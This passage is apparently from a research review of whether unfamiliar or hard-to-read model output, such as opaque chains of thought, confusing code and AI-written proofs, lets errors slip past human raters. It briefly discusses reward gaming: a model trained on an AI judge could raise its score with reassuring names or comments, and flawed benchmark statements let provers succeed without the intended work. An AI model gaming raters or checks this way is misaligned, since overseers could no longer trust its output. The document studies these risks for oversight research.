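The reward depended only on the final answer, so only a small penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged changes in style. Solving a problem several times may also have helped the model catch its own mistakes, in which case the odd style became more common because it was useful. Neither explanation involves any pressure to mislead people.

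The experiment does not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of length, because longer solutions are harder to check in 45 seconds even if every line is conventional. Kirchner and colleagues also report overall accuracy without saying whether raters mostly approved wrong solutions or rejected correct ones, so it is unclear whether adding human ratings to the training would reinforce the strange style or discourage it.

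Kirchner and colleagues also tested their RLHF-like reward, which depends only on a small AI checker's score, and updated the checker after each round. Ten raters judged solutions from three successive rounds, with one minute per solution, and their accuracy did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that such training is harmless, because the raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice could have offset a real decline in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues themselves call the pilot potentially flawed.

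In the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding correctness had little effect on missed errors, which seems to contradict the main result. The difference may depend on whether the text helped to produce the answer. In the reading task, the model stated its choice first and argued for it afterwards, so a reward for the right choice did little to shape the argument. Raters found those arguments unconvincing and often said that they were unsure. In the word problems, the working came before the answer and helped to produce it, so training for correct answers was more likely to change it. Raters in Wen and colleagues' programming task could also run the code, which makes strange code less of an obstacle than strange arithmetic.

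### Reasoning models and weaker readers

Rewarding correct final answers has since become a standard way to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Companies often show users only a summary of this reasoning, and a rater may judge only the answer. Measurements of the legibility of this reasoning are therefore more relevant to monitoring models than to rating their answers, but they show whether the effect that Kirchner and colleagues saw is common.

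*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4. Legibility, which it defines more narrowly than Kirchner and colleagues do, is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the reasoning includes all the necessary steps. Reasoning in a language the reader does not know can have perfect coverage and no legibility, which a translator could fix. If the reasoning is clear but skips the hard part, its coverage is poor, and changing the format will not restore the missing step.

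In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found mostly the second problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To test the reasoning, they deleted the answer from it and asked another AI model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer from what was left, once with the question and once without. If both attempts gave the same result, they counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own.

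Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out concrete steps, such as the equations of lines and their intersection. On tasks such as manipulating a matrix, its reasoning often shrank to a general plan without intermediate results, even as its answers improved. Where the model's reasoning became vague, training it to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. It seems the model did not need the written steps on these tasks, so nothing kept them informative.

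This is a somewhat harsh test of how checkable an answer is, because a rater can normally see the question. But it is also lenient, because reasoning can point to the right answer without containing every step. The effect also varied, with sufficiency rising reliably on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. A little supervised training on good examples beforehand raised it further. Rewarding only correct answers can make reasoning less checkable, but this depends on the task and on how the model reasoned before training.

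Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 12 finished models instead of following one through training. They collected 84,396 chains of thought on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two much weaker models longer and longer openings of each chain and recorded how often the weak models reached the right answer. They scored reasoning as more legible the more it helped the weak models, averaged over all the openings.

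The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but ranked 11th out of 12 for legibility. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and legibility, and conclude that more accurate models tend to be less legible. But in their table, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for the third-highest accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for legibility. The correlation calculated from the ranks of the 12 models is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. The table does show that highly accurate models can be either hard or easy for weaker readers to follow.

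Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether weak models could tell correct reasoning from wrong reasoning, which is closer to a rater's job. On mathematics, the weak models did this better when the reasoning came from more legible models. The difference was large when the errors were the models' own rather than planted by the researchers. One weak checker scored 0.80 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines catching errors with avoiding false accusations. On science questions, legibility made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the checkers lacked the knowledge needed.

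On the logic puzzles, the checker more often marked correct chains of thought as wrong when the reasoning was less legible, but it did not clearly miss more of the wrong ones. If human raters reacted the same way, training would discourage answers that are hard to follow. On mathematics, however, the checker also missed more errors when the reasoning was less legible. No people took part in these tests, so they don't show which pattern human raters would follow.

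Reward models, at least, do not seem to take legibility into account. Roytburg and colleagues scored the reasoning with two general reward models and a third that rates individual steps. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores had almost no correlation with legibility (between −0.09 and −0.05 when they compared models). Reward models like these would neither push a language model to become harder to follow nor prevent it from becoming so.

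## Unfamiliar code in code review

Wen and colleagues' experiment did not show whether raters missed bugs because training had made the model's programs less readable. Other studies test readability separately by comparing how well people understand programs that look different but behave identically.

### How a reviewer checks a change

In many software teams, a programmer who wants to change shared code first submits the change to a colleague, who approves it or asks for corrections. The reviewer usually works out what the change is for, traces some values through the code, looks for familiar kinds of mistakes, and runs tests.

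Suppose an online shop should record and ship an order once the customer has paid. The change contains this line:

```
if (paid) record(order); ship(order);
```

In C and Java, an "if" without curly braces controls only the next instruction. The program therefore records only paid orders but ships every order. The same program is easier to check with braces and a line break:

```
if (paid) { record(order); }
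ship(order);
```

A reviewer may read the first version as a sentence, "if paid, record and ship", which matches the purpose of the change. When tracing an unpaid order, the reviewer then skips both instructions and concludes that nothing ships. Looking for familiar mistakes catches the bug only if the reviewer already knows this one. A test with a paid order gives the right result, but one with an unpaid order would expose the bug because the computer runs the code as written. A reviewer who has already traced that case by hand may see no need to test it.

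### Atoms of confusion

In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) use the term "atom of confusion" for a very short piece of valid code that programmers often misread, although they read an equivalent version more accurately. Confusion here means that a person predicts one output and the computer produces another. The researchers took their candidate atoms from the winners of a contest for unreadable C programs.

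The following pair is harmless, because both versions print 11.

| Confusing | Plain |
|---|---|
| `printf("%d", 013);` | `printf("%d", 11);` |

In C, a leading zero means that the number is in base eight, so 013 is 11 (1 × 8 + 3). For *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) asked 14 programmers to explain their reasoning as they worked out what short programs would print. One student, who had apparently never met this notation, read 013 as 13, reasoning that the computer had no need to store the zero. Another thought that the zero "means nothing" in Python and assumed the same for C. This was wrong about Python too, since older versions also read 013 as 11 and newer ones reject it.

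In the original experiment, 73 people each predicted the output of 84 short programs. Of the 19 patterns tested, 15 caused significantly more mistakes than their plain versions. In a talk on the study, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues reported that writing a number in base eight lowered the share of correct answers by 60 percentage points. The smallest drop among those 15 patterns was 10 points, for using a number where a reader would expect a true-or-false condition.

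Another 43 people worked through four whole programs from the contest. With the atoms removed, people gave up a quarter as often and were five times as likely to get the entire output right. Ordinary code would probably benefit less, since contest entrants wrote these programs to be unreadable. The researchers had also replaced meaningful names with labels such as V1 in both versions, so participants could not infer the code's purpose from names, as a reviewer normally can.

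Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, tested Java versions of 14 patterns on 132 computer science students, most of them in their first year. The students first predicted what programs would print. They then saw two versions of other programs side by side, one with the pattern and one without, and said which was more confusing. The table shows the results of both tasks for some of the patterns.

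| Pattern | Wrong prediction, confusing version | Wrong prediction, plain version | Called the "confusing" version more confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in base eight | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Decimal converted to a whole number | 13 of 23 (57%) | 1 of 19 (5%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Missing braces | 13 of 32 (41%) | 4 of 31 (13%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Bad indentation, no braces | 17 of 33 (52%) | 0 of 26 (0%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
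| Bad indentation, with braces | 2 of 33 (6%) | 0 of 24 (0%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| All 14 patterns | 145 of 390 (37%) | 55 of 410 (13%) | 263 of 485 (54%) |

The atoms nearly tripled the error rate overall, and seven of the 14 had a statistically significant effect on their own. The estimates for single patterns are rough. Langhout and Aniche's largest estimate, that bad indentation without braces raises the odds of a mistake 56-fold, has a confidence interval from 3 to 999. One pattern, a variable reused for a second purpose, led to slightly fewer errors than the plain version, with 48% of predictions wrong compared with 56%.

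Students often could not tell which code they would misread. Most called badly indented code confusing even when it had braces, but almost all predicted its output correctly. Few called the base-eight number confusing, though 80% got it wrong. The plain Java version, which spelled out the conversion from base eight, was hard too. Someone who reads 013 as 13, when it is 11 in base eight, sees nothing odd about it. Being suspicious of strange-looking text may therefore do little to help raters catch code that looks ordinary but means something else.

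### From misreading code to missing bugs

These experiments measured comprehension, and a misreading can affect a review in different ways. If a programmer wanted 13 and wrote 013, a reviewer who reads 13 will miss the bug. If the programmer wanted 11, the same reviewer may report an error where there is none. The first mistake rewards a model for confusing code and the second penalises it, so the error rates in the table don't show whether training would encourage or discourage such code.

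Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which developers made a decision more like a code reviewer's. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while the label had no clear effect. This is better evidence than the studies of atoms that presentation can hide bugs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because a long series of ordinary nested conditions is complex even to someone who reads such code every day.

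Much of the research on names, layout and nesting measures only whether people understand correct code, or how long they take:

- **Names and control flow.** Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) had people predict the output of Python and JavaScript functions after renaming variables, giving them misleading names or rearranging the order of execution. People generally took longer and tended to be less accurate.
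- **Nesting.** An eye-tracking study by Park and colleagues, cited by Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, found that people looked at code for less time when it had less nesting. Whether the code was correct made no difference to the total time.
- **Loops and negation.** Langhout and Aniche describe an experiment by Ajami and colleagues with 220 professional programmers, who found loops harder than plain conditions, and loops that count down harder than loops that count up. The code that took people longest was not necessarily the code they got wrong.

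The last result is a reason not to use reading time as a measure of missed errors, and the Java students showed that opinions are a poor measure too. In a study of 11 style rules by dos Santos and Gerosa, also cited by Langhout and Aniche, programmers judged code more readable when it followed seven of the rules and less readable when it followed one. The other three made no clear difference. These judgments don't show whether the rules help anyone find bugs.

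Studies of real projects disagree about whether atoms are linked to bugs. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found atoms about once every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects, and a strong correlation between atoms and changes that fix bugs. But *Studying and Improving Code Understandability through Atoms of Confusion* found that atoms generally did not make code more prone to defects in open-source Java projects. The studies used different languages and measures, and neither can show that an atom caused a reviewer to miss something. The correlation in the 2018 study may exist because programmers write more atoms and more bugs in difficult parts of a program.

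### When a pattern becomes familiar

Atoms are unfamiliar only to some readers. In the think-aloud study, five students gave wrong outputs for 14 of the 40 programs they saw, while nine professional C++ programmers did so for 3 of 72. Gopstein and colleagues attributed nine of the students' errors at least partly to code the students did not seem to have met before. They attributed none of the professionals' errors to unfamiliar code, tracing them instead to a lapse of attention and two false beliefs about constructions the programmers already knew.

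The groups were small, and five of the professionals were developers of a popular C++ library, so the difference between ordinary reviewers may be narrower. The result still suggests that practice removes much of the effect. Some style guides, including the one for Linux, recommend leaving out braces in certain places. People who work under such a rule probably read the shop's "if" correctly without thinking about it, but a newcomer to the team may not.

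People can still misunderstand a pattern they see often. Langhout and Aniche's students mostly recognised `V2++`, which adds one to a variable but returns the old value. But 17 of 31 predictions were wrong when a program used that value immediately, compared with 3 of 35 when the two steps were separate. Many students confused it with `++V2`, which returns the new value. A person can hold such a belief for years if nobody corrects it. In the think-aloud study, some participants also reached correct answers using wrong rules, so even a good record does not prove that a reviewer understands a pattern.

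In Ajami and colleagues' experiment, experience made little difference to the results. This need not contradict the think-aloud study, because every professional has seen loops and negations. They are hard because they take more steps to work through, and practice may help less with that than with an unknown symbol. *How Does Experience Influence Developer Perceptions of Atoms of Confusion* (2026) describes a plan to test directly whether programming experience changes how atoms affect reading time and the repairs people prefer.

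People who rate a model's code could get used to its odd habits within weeks if they learn after each session which bugs they missed. Without that feedback, they may only become more comfortable with code they still misread.

### People reviewing code written by AI

Code from language models generally looks normal. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes it as concise, uniform and full of recurring patterns, but finds that its defects differ systematically from those in human-written code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work that identified ten kinds of bug unlike those people usually write. Other researchers found that code from Codex, an early OpenAI model, contained names that suggested the wrong algorithm.

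Code in a familiar format could still mislead a reviewer if its errors are unfamiliar. For example, the name "sort_by_date" is misleading if the function sorts by something else. A reviewer who looks for typical human slips may miss other kinds of mistakes.

AI code can still depart from a team's habits. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) studied developers working on projects they knew well. One complained of having to fix more problems with conventions and style, and another of having to simplify the AI's code. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so these complaints may be less common now.

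Several experiments tested how people react to being told that code came from an AI. Khojah and colleagues gave 32 practitioners four short files written by people, and falsely labelled some parts as the work of an AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled parts longer, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The lengths of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them. The extra time may have helped participants find faults, since a study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs.

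Tang and colleagues ran a laboratory study of 28 people, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Participants could not reliably recognise AI-written code on their own. Those who knew where the code came from searched and checked more, and were better at repairing it. Labelling code as AI-written may therefore make up for the lack of any visible warning in the code itself.

The effect of labeling code as AI-assisted could fade as AI use becomes routine. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers, almost all of whom used AI to write code themselves, review the same four pieces of code. Saying that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or the number of comments they left. But when the supposed author was senior, they rated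 the same code as slightly better, more secure and more readable. Raters could similarly favor output from a model they trust.

Butler and colleagues measured ratings and numbers of comments, not bugs found. They noticed that some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study they began requiring at least one comment. The engineers knew that nothing depended on their reviews, so this is weak evidence about how often bugs get past reviewers at work.

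In surveys, reviewers describe themselves as stricter with AI. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If some uncertainty remained, 44% would block a change written by AI, compared with 19% for one written by a person. With AI-written changes, they also relied less on tests and more on working through critical cases themselves, which is harder when the code is confusing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) similarly found that reviewers were less willing to accept an AI's change without an explanation, even if it had passed the automatic tests. Both surveys asked about human authors first and AI second, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

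Records of reviewers' behaviour are more mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that, between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183% while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines declined. Cleaner code could also explain that decline. But reviewers can be stricter about each change they examine closely and still give each line less attention, because they have much more code to read. Unfamiliar constructions are riskier when reviewers have no time to look them up.

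### A language model as second reviewer

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) compared people's brain responses with a language model's "surprise" at the same Java code. Surprise here is one divided by the probability the model assigns to each next piece of text, so a piece with a probability of 1% scores 100. The brain data came from 24 people who read code while wearing electrodes, and included a signal that also appears when a sentence ends in an unexpected but plausible way.

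In confusing code, patterns that were harder for the model to predict also tended to produce a stronger brain signal (correlation 0.47). In the plain versions, there was practically no correlation (0.05). Searching for places where code became especially hard for the model to predict found 46 of the 72 known confusing patterns (64%), but it also flagged 27 of the 72 plain counterparts.

A model could therefore point a reviewer to lines that deserve a slower reading, but with many needless warnings. It would probably work less well on its own output, since models tend to write code to which they assign high probability. If training had moved a model towards an unusual notation, it would no longer rate that notation as improbable, so the check should come from a different model. Surprise also doesn't imply misreading. The brain signal shows only that people reacted to the code, and a model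 can assign a line low probability and still interpret it correctly.

van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, tested interpretation more directly, using C++ code from three widely used libraries. ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Gemini predicted the output of five samples per pattern, with and without the atom. Numbers in base eight reduced ChatGPT's correct predictions from five to two and Copilot's from five to four. Missing braces cost each of them one. Several patterns that confuse people, including `V2++` and unclear operator order, made no difference to any of the models.

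With only five samples, a difference of one means little, and these were free models rather than the strongest available. Still, the results suggest that a model could catch some of the misreadings that people make. People and models may also share a weakness, since the models misread base-eight numbers as decimal, as the students did. When a person and a model both approve a change containing such a number, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

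The kind of question a reviewer asks the model also matters. When van de Wetering and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Copilot to explain code in words, the explanations were almost always correct, and accuracy fell only to 90% for base-eight numbers. A model can describe what a function is for without working out every value. Asking what happens to an unpaid order, or running that case, is therefore a better check of the shop's code than asking for a summary.

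Unlike those two studies, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) asked models to find bugs. It used small sets of five functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. Other bugs were wrong only by the conventions of an industry, such as the way insurers divide a premium over part of a year. Detection rates for these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Superficial features can also mislead models. In a study cited by Van de Wetering and colleagues, variable names, claims about the author and comments declaring the code correct lowered the accuracy of AI judges by up to 26.7 percentage points. A model trained on such a judge's scores could score higher by adding a reassuring name or comment, even if every human reviewer ignored it.

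## Unfamiliar arguments in proof checking

Someone who cannot follow a written mathematical proof usually has no way to test it, as a code reviewer can by running a program, so they have to keep reading, take the unclear part on trust or give up. Most research on how people check proofs used arguments written by other people, often students. AI systems now write proofs too, sometimes using arguments that a human author would not use.

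### How readers check a proof

If n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. A sound proof of this claim starts from the assumption that n is not a multiple of 3, so n is either 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. Squaring gives 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 in the first case and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1 in the second. Neither is a multiple of 3, so n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is. A flawed argument starts from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3, then writes n as 3m and calculates n² = (3m)² = 3(3m²). The algebra is correct, but writing n as 3m assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

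To catch this, a reader has to look at the overall plan and ask whether the argument starts from the right assumptions and ends at the right conclusion. A reader who checked only whether each line follows from earlier ones could approve every calculation in the flawed argument. Cues about the author's competence also influence how closely readers check the plan and the individual steps.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates these two arguments and two other flawed ones, all written by students. On first reading, 15 of the undergraduates' 32 judgements were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were unsure. Selden and Selden compare this to guessing, which is a little harsh, since 15 of the 23 definite answers were right. But only two undergraduates rejected the argument that assumes its own conclusion, and four accepted it. The undergraduates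 mostly checked local details such as the algebra. Some also objected to mistakes in a part of another argument that didn't affect whether the argument worked.

By the end of the interviews, which lasted about an hour, 26 of the students' 32 judgements were correct. The interviewer, who also taught their course on proofs, encouraged them to keep thinking but did not reveal which arguments were sound. A rater who has a deadline and no interviewer probably judges more like the students did on their first reading.

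Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians, followed by harder ones from number theory, in which none of them specialised. Seven of the eight worked out the plan first and then went line by line. They agreed that the argument with the misplaced assumption was invalid. Across all the arguments, there were 225 occasions when a mathematician read a step that could be right or wrong. They accepted the step without comment on 122 of these, rejected it on 20 and could not decide on 6. On the other 77 they stopped to reason, sometimes quite informally. One mathematician met the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, tried a = 2, got 10 and moved on. (The claim is true, but a single case does not prove it.)

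Some mathematicians withheld approval from sound proofs because the presentation was poor or terse. One rejected the sound student proof because its first three lines were awkward. Four of the eight could not tell whether one step in a published proof was justified, and three of those four declined to give a verdict.

The mathematicians disagreed most about an argument that jumps from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that n is a multiple of 3. All eight saw that a standard theorem about prime numbers fills the gap, but they struggled to decide whether it was acceptable for a student to leave that theorem out.

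In an eye-tracking study by Inglis and Alcock, summarised in *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), all the mathematicians rejected the clearly flawed arguments, while undergraduates did so about half the time. On arguments of debatable validity, the two groups did not differ significantly. The undergraduates spent more of their time looking at formulas, and the mathematicians spent more of theirs checking whether each line followed from the last. Several of Weber's participants described surveying the whole argument before going into detail, but neither group in the eye-tracking study visibly did this, so experts' accounts of how they check proofs may not match what they do.

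Weber also cites a 1989 study by Martin and Harel, in which trainee primary school teachers often accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column layout but rejected valid proofs written as paragraphs. The two-column layout was the more familiar one, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar formats made raters miss errors.

Professional mathematicians are also less likely to accept unusual kinds of proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted an argument that relied on a computer and 39% accepted an entirely visual one, while more than 98% accepted each of two textbook proofs and more than 98% rejected an argument from examples. The mathematicians disagreed about what counts as a proof, so these figures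 do not measure missed errors, but a model trained on such verdicts would learn to write proofs in a textbook style.

### Expert-sounding text without an expert

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, argue that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", their impression of how convincing it is before they check the steps. In a proof that smells right, a reader can tell which part is difficult, which parts are routine and why the strategy ought to succeed. If one wrong sign invalidates a long calculation but the strategy is clear, somebody can probably repair it. Klowden and Tao think mathematicians already rely on smell too much, because papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages and referees do not always check every line.

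A proof's appearance is a useful cue to its correctness because writing a proof that looks right takes mostly the same skills as getting it right. An author who lacks those skills usually leaves visible signs of trouble. Language models can make a flawed proof look right because they learn from expert writing how a proof should look. Klowden and Tao describe AI-generated mathematics that appears flawless but contains elementary mistakes, such as treating every odd number as prime.

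Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all manuscripts are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones seem expertly written. A manuscript that seems expert is then sound 82% of the time. If 90% of flawed manuscripts come to seem expert as well, that figure drops to 50%. The impression of expertise then no longer helps readers judge whether a manuscript is sound, but those who don't notice the change will keep trusting it.

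In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. Readers learn to judge the reliability of human-written papers from the exposition, the handling of special cases and whether the techniques are standard. When all the papers come from one source, these signs no longer distinguish correct papers from incorrect ones, so anyone who wanted to build on one would have to check it in full. This is a strict standard, since published human papers also contain errors, as Kontorovich acknowledges.

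Both essays draw on professional experience, not on measurements of how often readers miss errors. The danger they describe comes mainly from text that looks familiar. In Eriksson's experiment, people with scientific or mathematical degrees were not impressed by the meaningless equation, but their training may protect them less when nothing in the text looks out of place.

A correct proof can also fail the smell test. Klowden and Tao note that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with little scrutiny and are very sceptical of surprising ones, even when every line is correct. They also expect AI to produce "odorless" proofs, which pass a computer check but give a reader little sense of why the result is true.

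### AI proofs of Euclid's propositions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, tested whether AI systems argue differently from people. They had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek treatise on geometry and number theory. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite, but no human proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and the two newer models went through it once each.

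An AI judge then compared every proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation. It checked whether the two cited the same results and, if not, whether they reached the same main intermediate conclusions. The table gives the final classification, after the researchers corrected errors.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same citations as the human proof | 4.6% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
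| Same path, different level of detail | 68.2% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| Different path | 27.2% | 7.3% | 34.6% |
| Average length in words (human proofs: 314) | 568 | 702 | 375 |

Opus took a different path from the human proof in 10% of cases where the human proof was shortest and 69% where it was longest. All three models tended to argue from definitions and axioms where Euclid cites an earlier theorem. Definitions and axioms made up about 40% of the citations in Opus's proofs and 13% in the human ones. For Proposition 5.18, the human proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems, while the AI proof works directly from the definition of proportion. The two proofs have no citations in common. Instructing GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

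Part of this gap may arise because Heath's text often leaves definitions and axioms unstated, whereas the models had to list everything they used. The comparison also used only one human version, and another mathematician might depart from Euclid as well. The finding that a quarter of Opus's proofs took a different path is better supported, because the two experts on the team agreed with the judge on all 18 different-path proofs they sampled, though they found four borderline.

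Li and colleagues suggest that such proofs are harder to read because they reach further back and have more connections to keep track of, but they did not test this on readers. Some readers could find these proofs easier, since a proof built from definitions requires them to remember fewer theorems, and each step may be easier to check even if the whole proof is harder to take in.

The judge initially marked 29 of Opus's 1,395 proofs as wrong, and the experts confirmed 26 of these errors. Opus then tried again with a description of the mistake, still without seeing the human proof, and eventually repaired all 26. In 11 of the original 26 faulty proofs, each step looked sound by itself, but the proof assumed contradictory positions for its points and lines. Checking inferences one at a time can miss such an error. The researchers found these 11 with a separate check of the geometry.

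The true number of errors may be higher, because the researchers told the judge to presume that a proof was valid unless it could document a definite flaw, and the experts did not look for missed errors among the hundreds of proofs that followed the human path. The judge found no errors in the proofs by the two newer models.

The other three flagged proofs were correct. They concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10, whose statements mention only square numbers, though the human proof also covers cubes. Opus proved exactly what was stated, but the judge compared its work with the longer human proof and reported a missing case. A rater with a reference solution could easily make the same mistake about any correct solution that takes an unexpected form.

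Graders can guard against this. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts mark AI solutions to competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. They told the experts to use the marking scheme as a guide and to credit valid approaches it did not anticipate. When more than one expert marked a solution, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Removing the reference solution would be a poor remedy, at least for AI graders. OpenAI's o3 scored proofs 0.9 points too high on average with only general instructions, and almost exactly right on average when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

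### What readers could confirm in OpenAI's proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A model had found the arguments, people had prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model had then translated the results into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of individual chapters, written for a review project in which they took part.

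Reviewers confirmed no errors in the main results, but their assessments varied in depth. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment. One reviewer of the first chapter recalculated the central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604, and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it.

The chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem in geometry, was the hardest to confirm. One reviewer recommended minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several passages were too compressed for an independent reader to verify. Neither found a mistake. Like the mathematicians in Weber's study who got stuck, the second reviewer withheld approval rather than assume the difficult passages were right. Lean had already checked the main result, so the reservation was about the written argument.

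In a chapter on quantum information, one formula contains the probability that something fails, which the manuscript marks with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to use the probability of success instead. In an early review, the reviewers reported an apparent error, and the altered formula did have counterexamples. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Converting an argument into another format before checking it can therefore introduce errors.

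Other researchers confirmed some of the conclusions without going through OpenAI's proofs. One later paper proved a stronger version of a result about how hard certain problems are to approximate, which implies OpenAI's version if both use the same definitions. Another gave a separate counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. This confirms that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim to have found infinitely many counterexamples. Such work checks the answer but not the written solution, like redoing the sum in the pencil problem.

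### A format that a program checks

The format of formal proofs in Lean is unfamiliar even to some mathematicians. Kontorovich mentions some who looked at Mathlib, Lean's main library, and understood nothing, even in their own fields. But nobody has to find a faulty step by reading, because a small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step does not, and a confident tone or an odd layout doesn't affect the result.

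The kernel is also much faster than human readers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) write in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that translating the proof into Lean and checking it took 17 hours, while mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report later that month.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what its authors intended. Klowden and Tao give Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, with the unstated assumption that natural numbers start at 1. If a formal version lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly certify that the statement is false.

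A formal statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a multiple of 7" is true because there are no such primes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a less obvious case in CombiBench, a set of problems for testing AI provers. In a problem about repeating sequences, N was meant to be the shortest period, the smallest positive shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. The formal version required that no number below N be a period. But a shift of 0 leaves every sequence unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period, and no sequence can meet the condition. An AI could prove the statement by deriving a contradiction from its assumptions, without doing the intended mathematics.

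Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks, which have 13 versions and about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the program proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of these defects were axioms that a prover could cite as established facts without proof, all in a single benchmark. Many of the remaining warnings concerned conventions that surprise people who know ordinary arithmetic. For example, in Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 is also 0. The totals are not error rates, because the same problem can appear in several versions and many warnings are harmless.

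Such defects distort test scores in both directions. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one AI prover solved three of them and another solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores because they are easier to prove.

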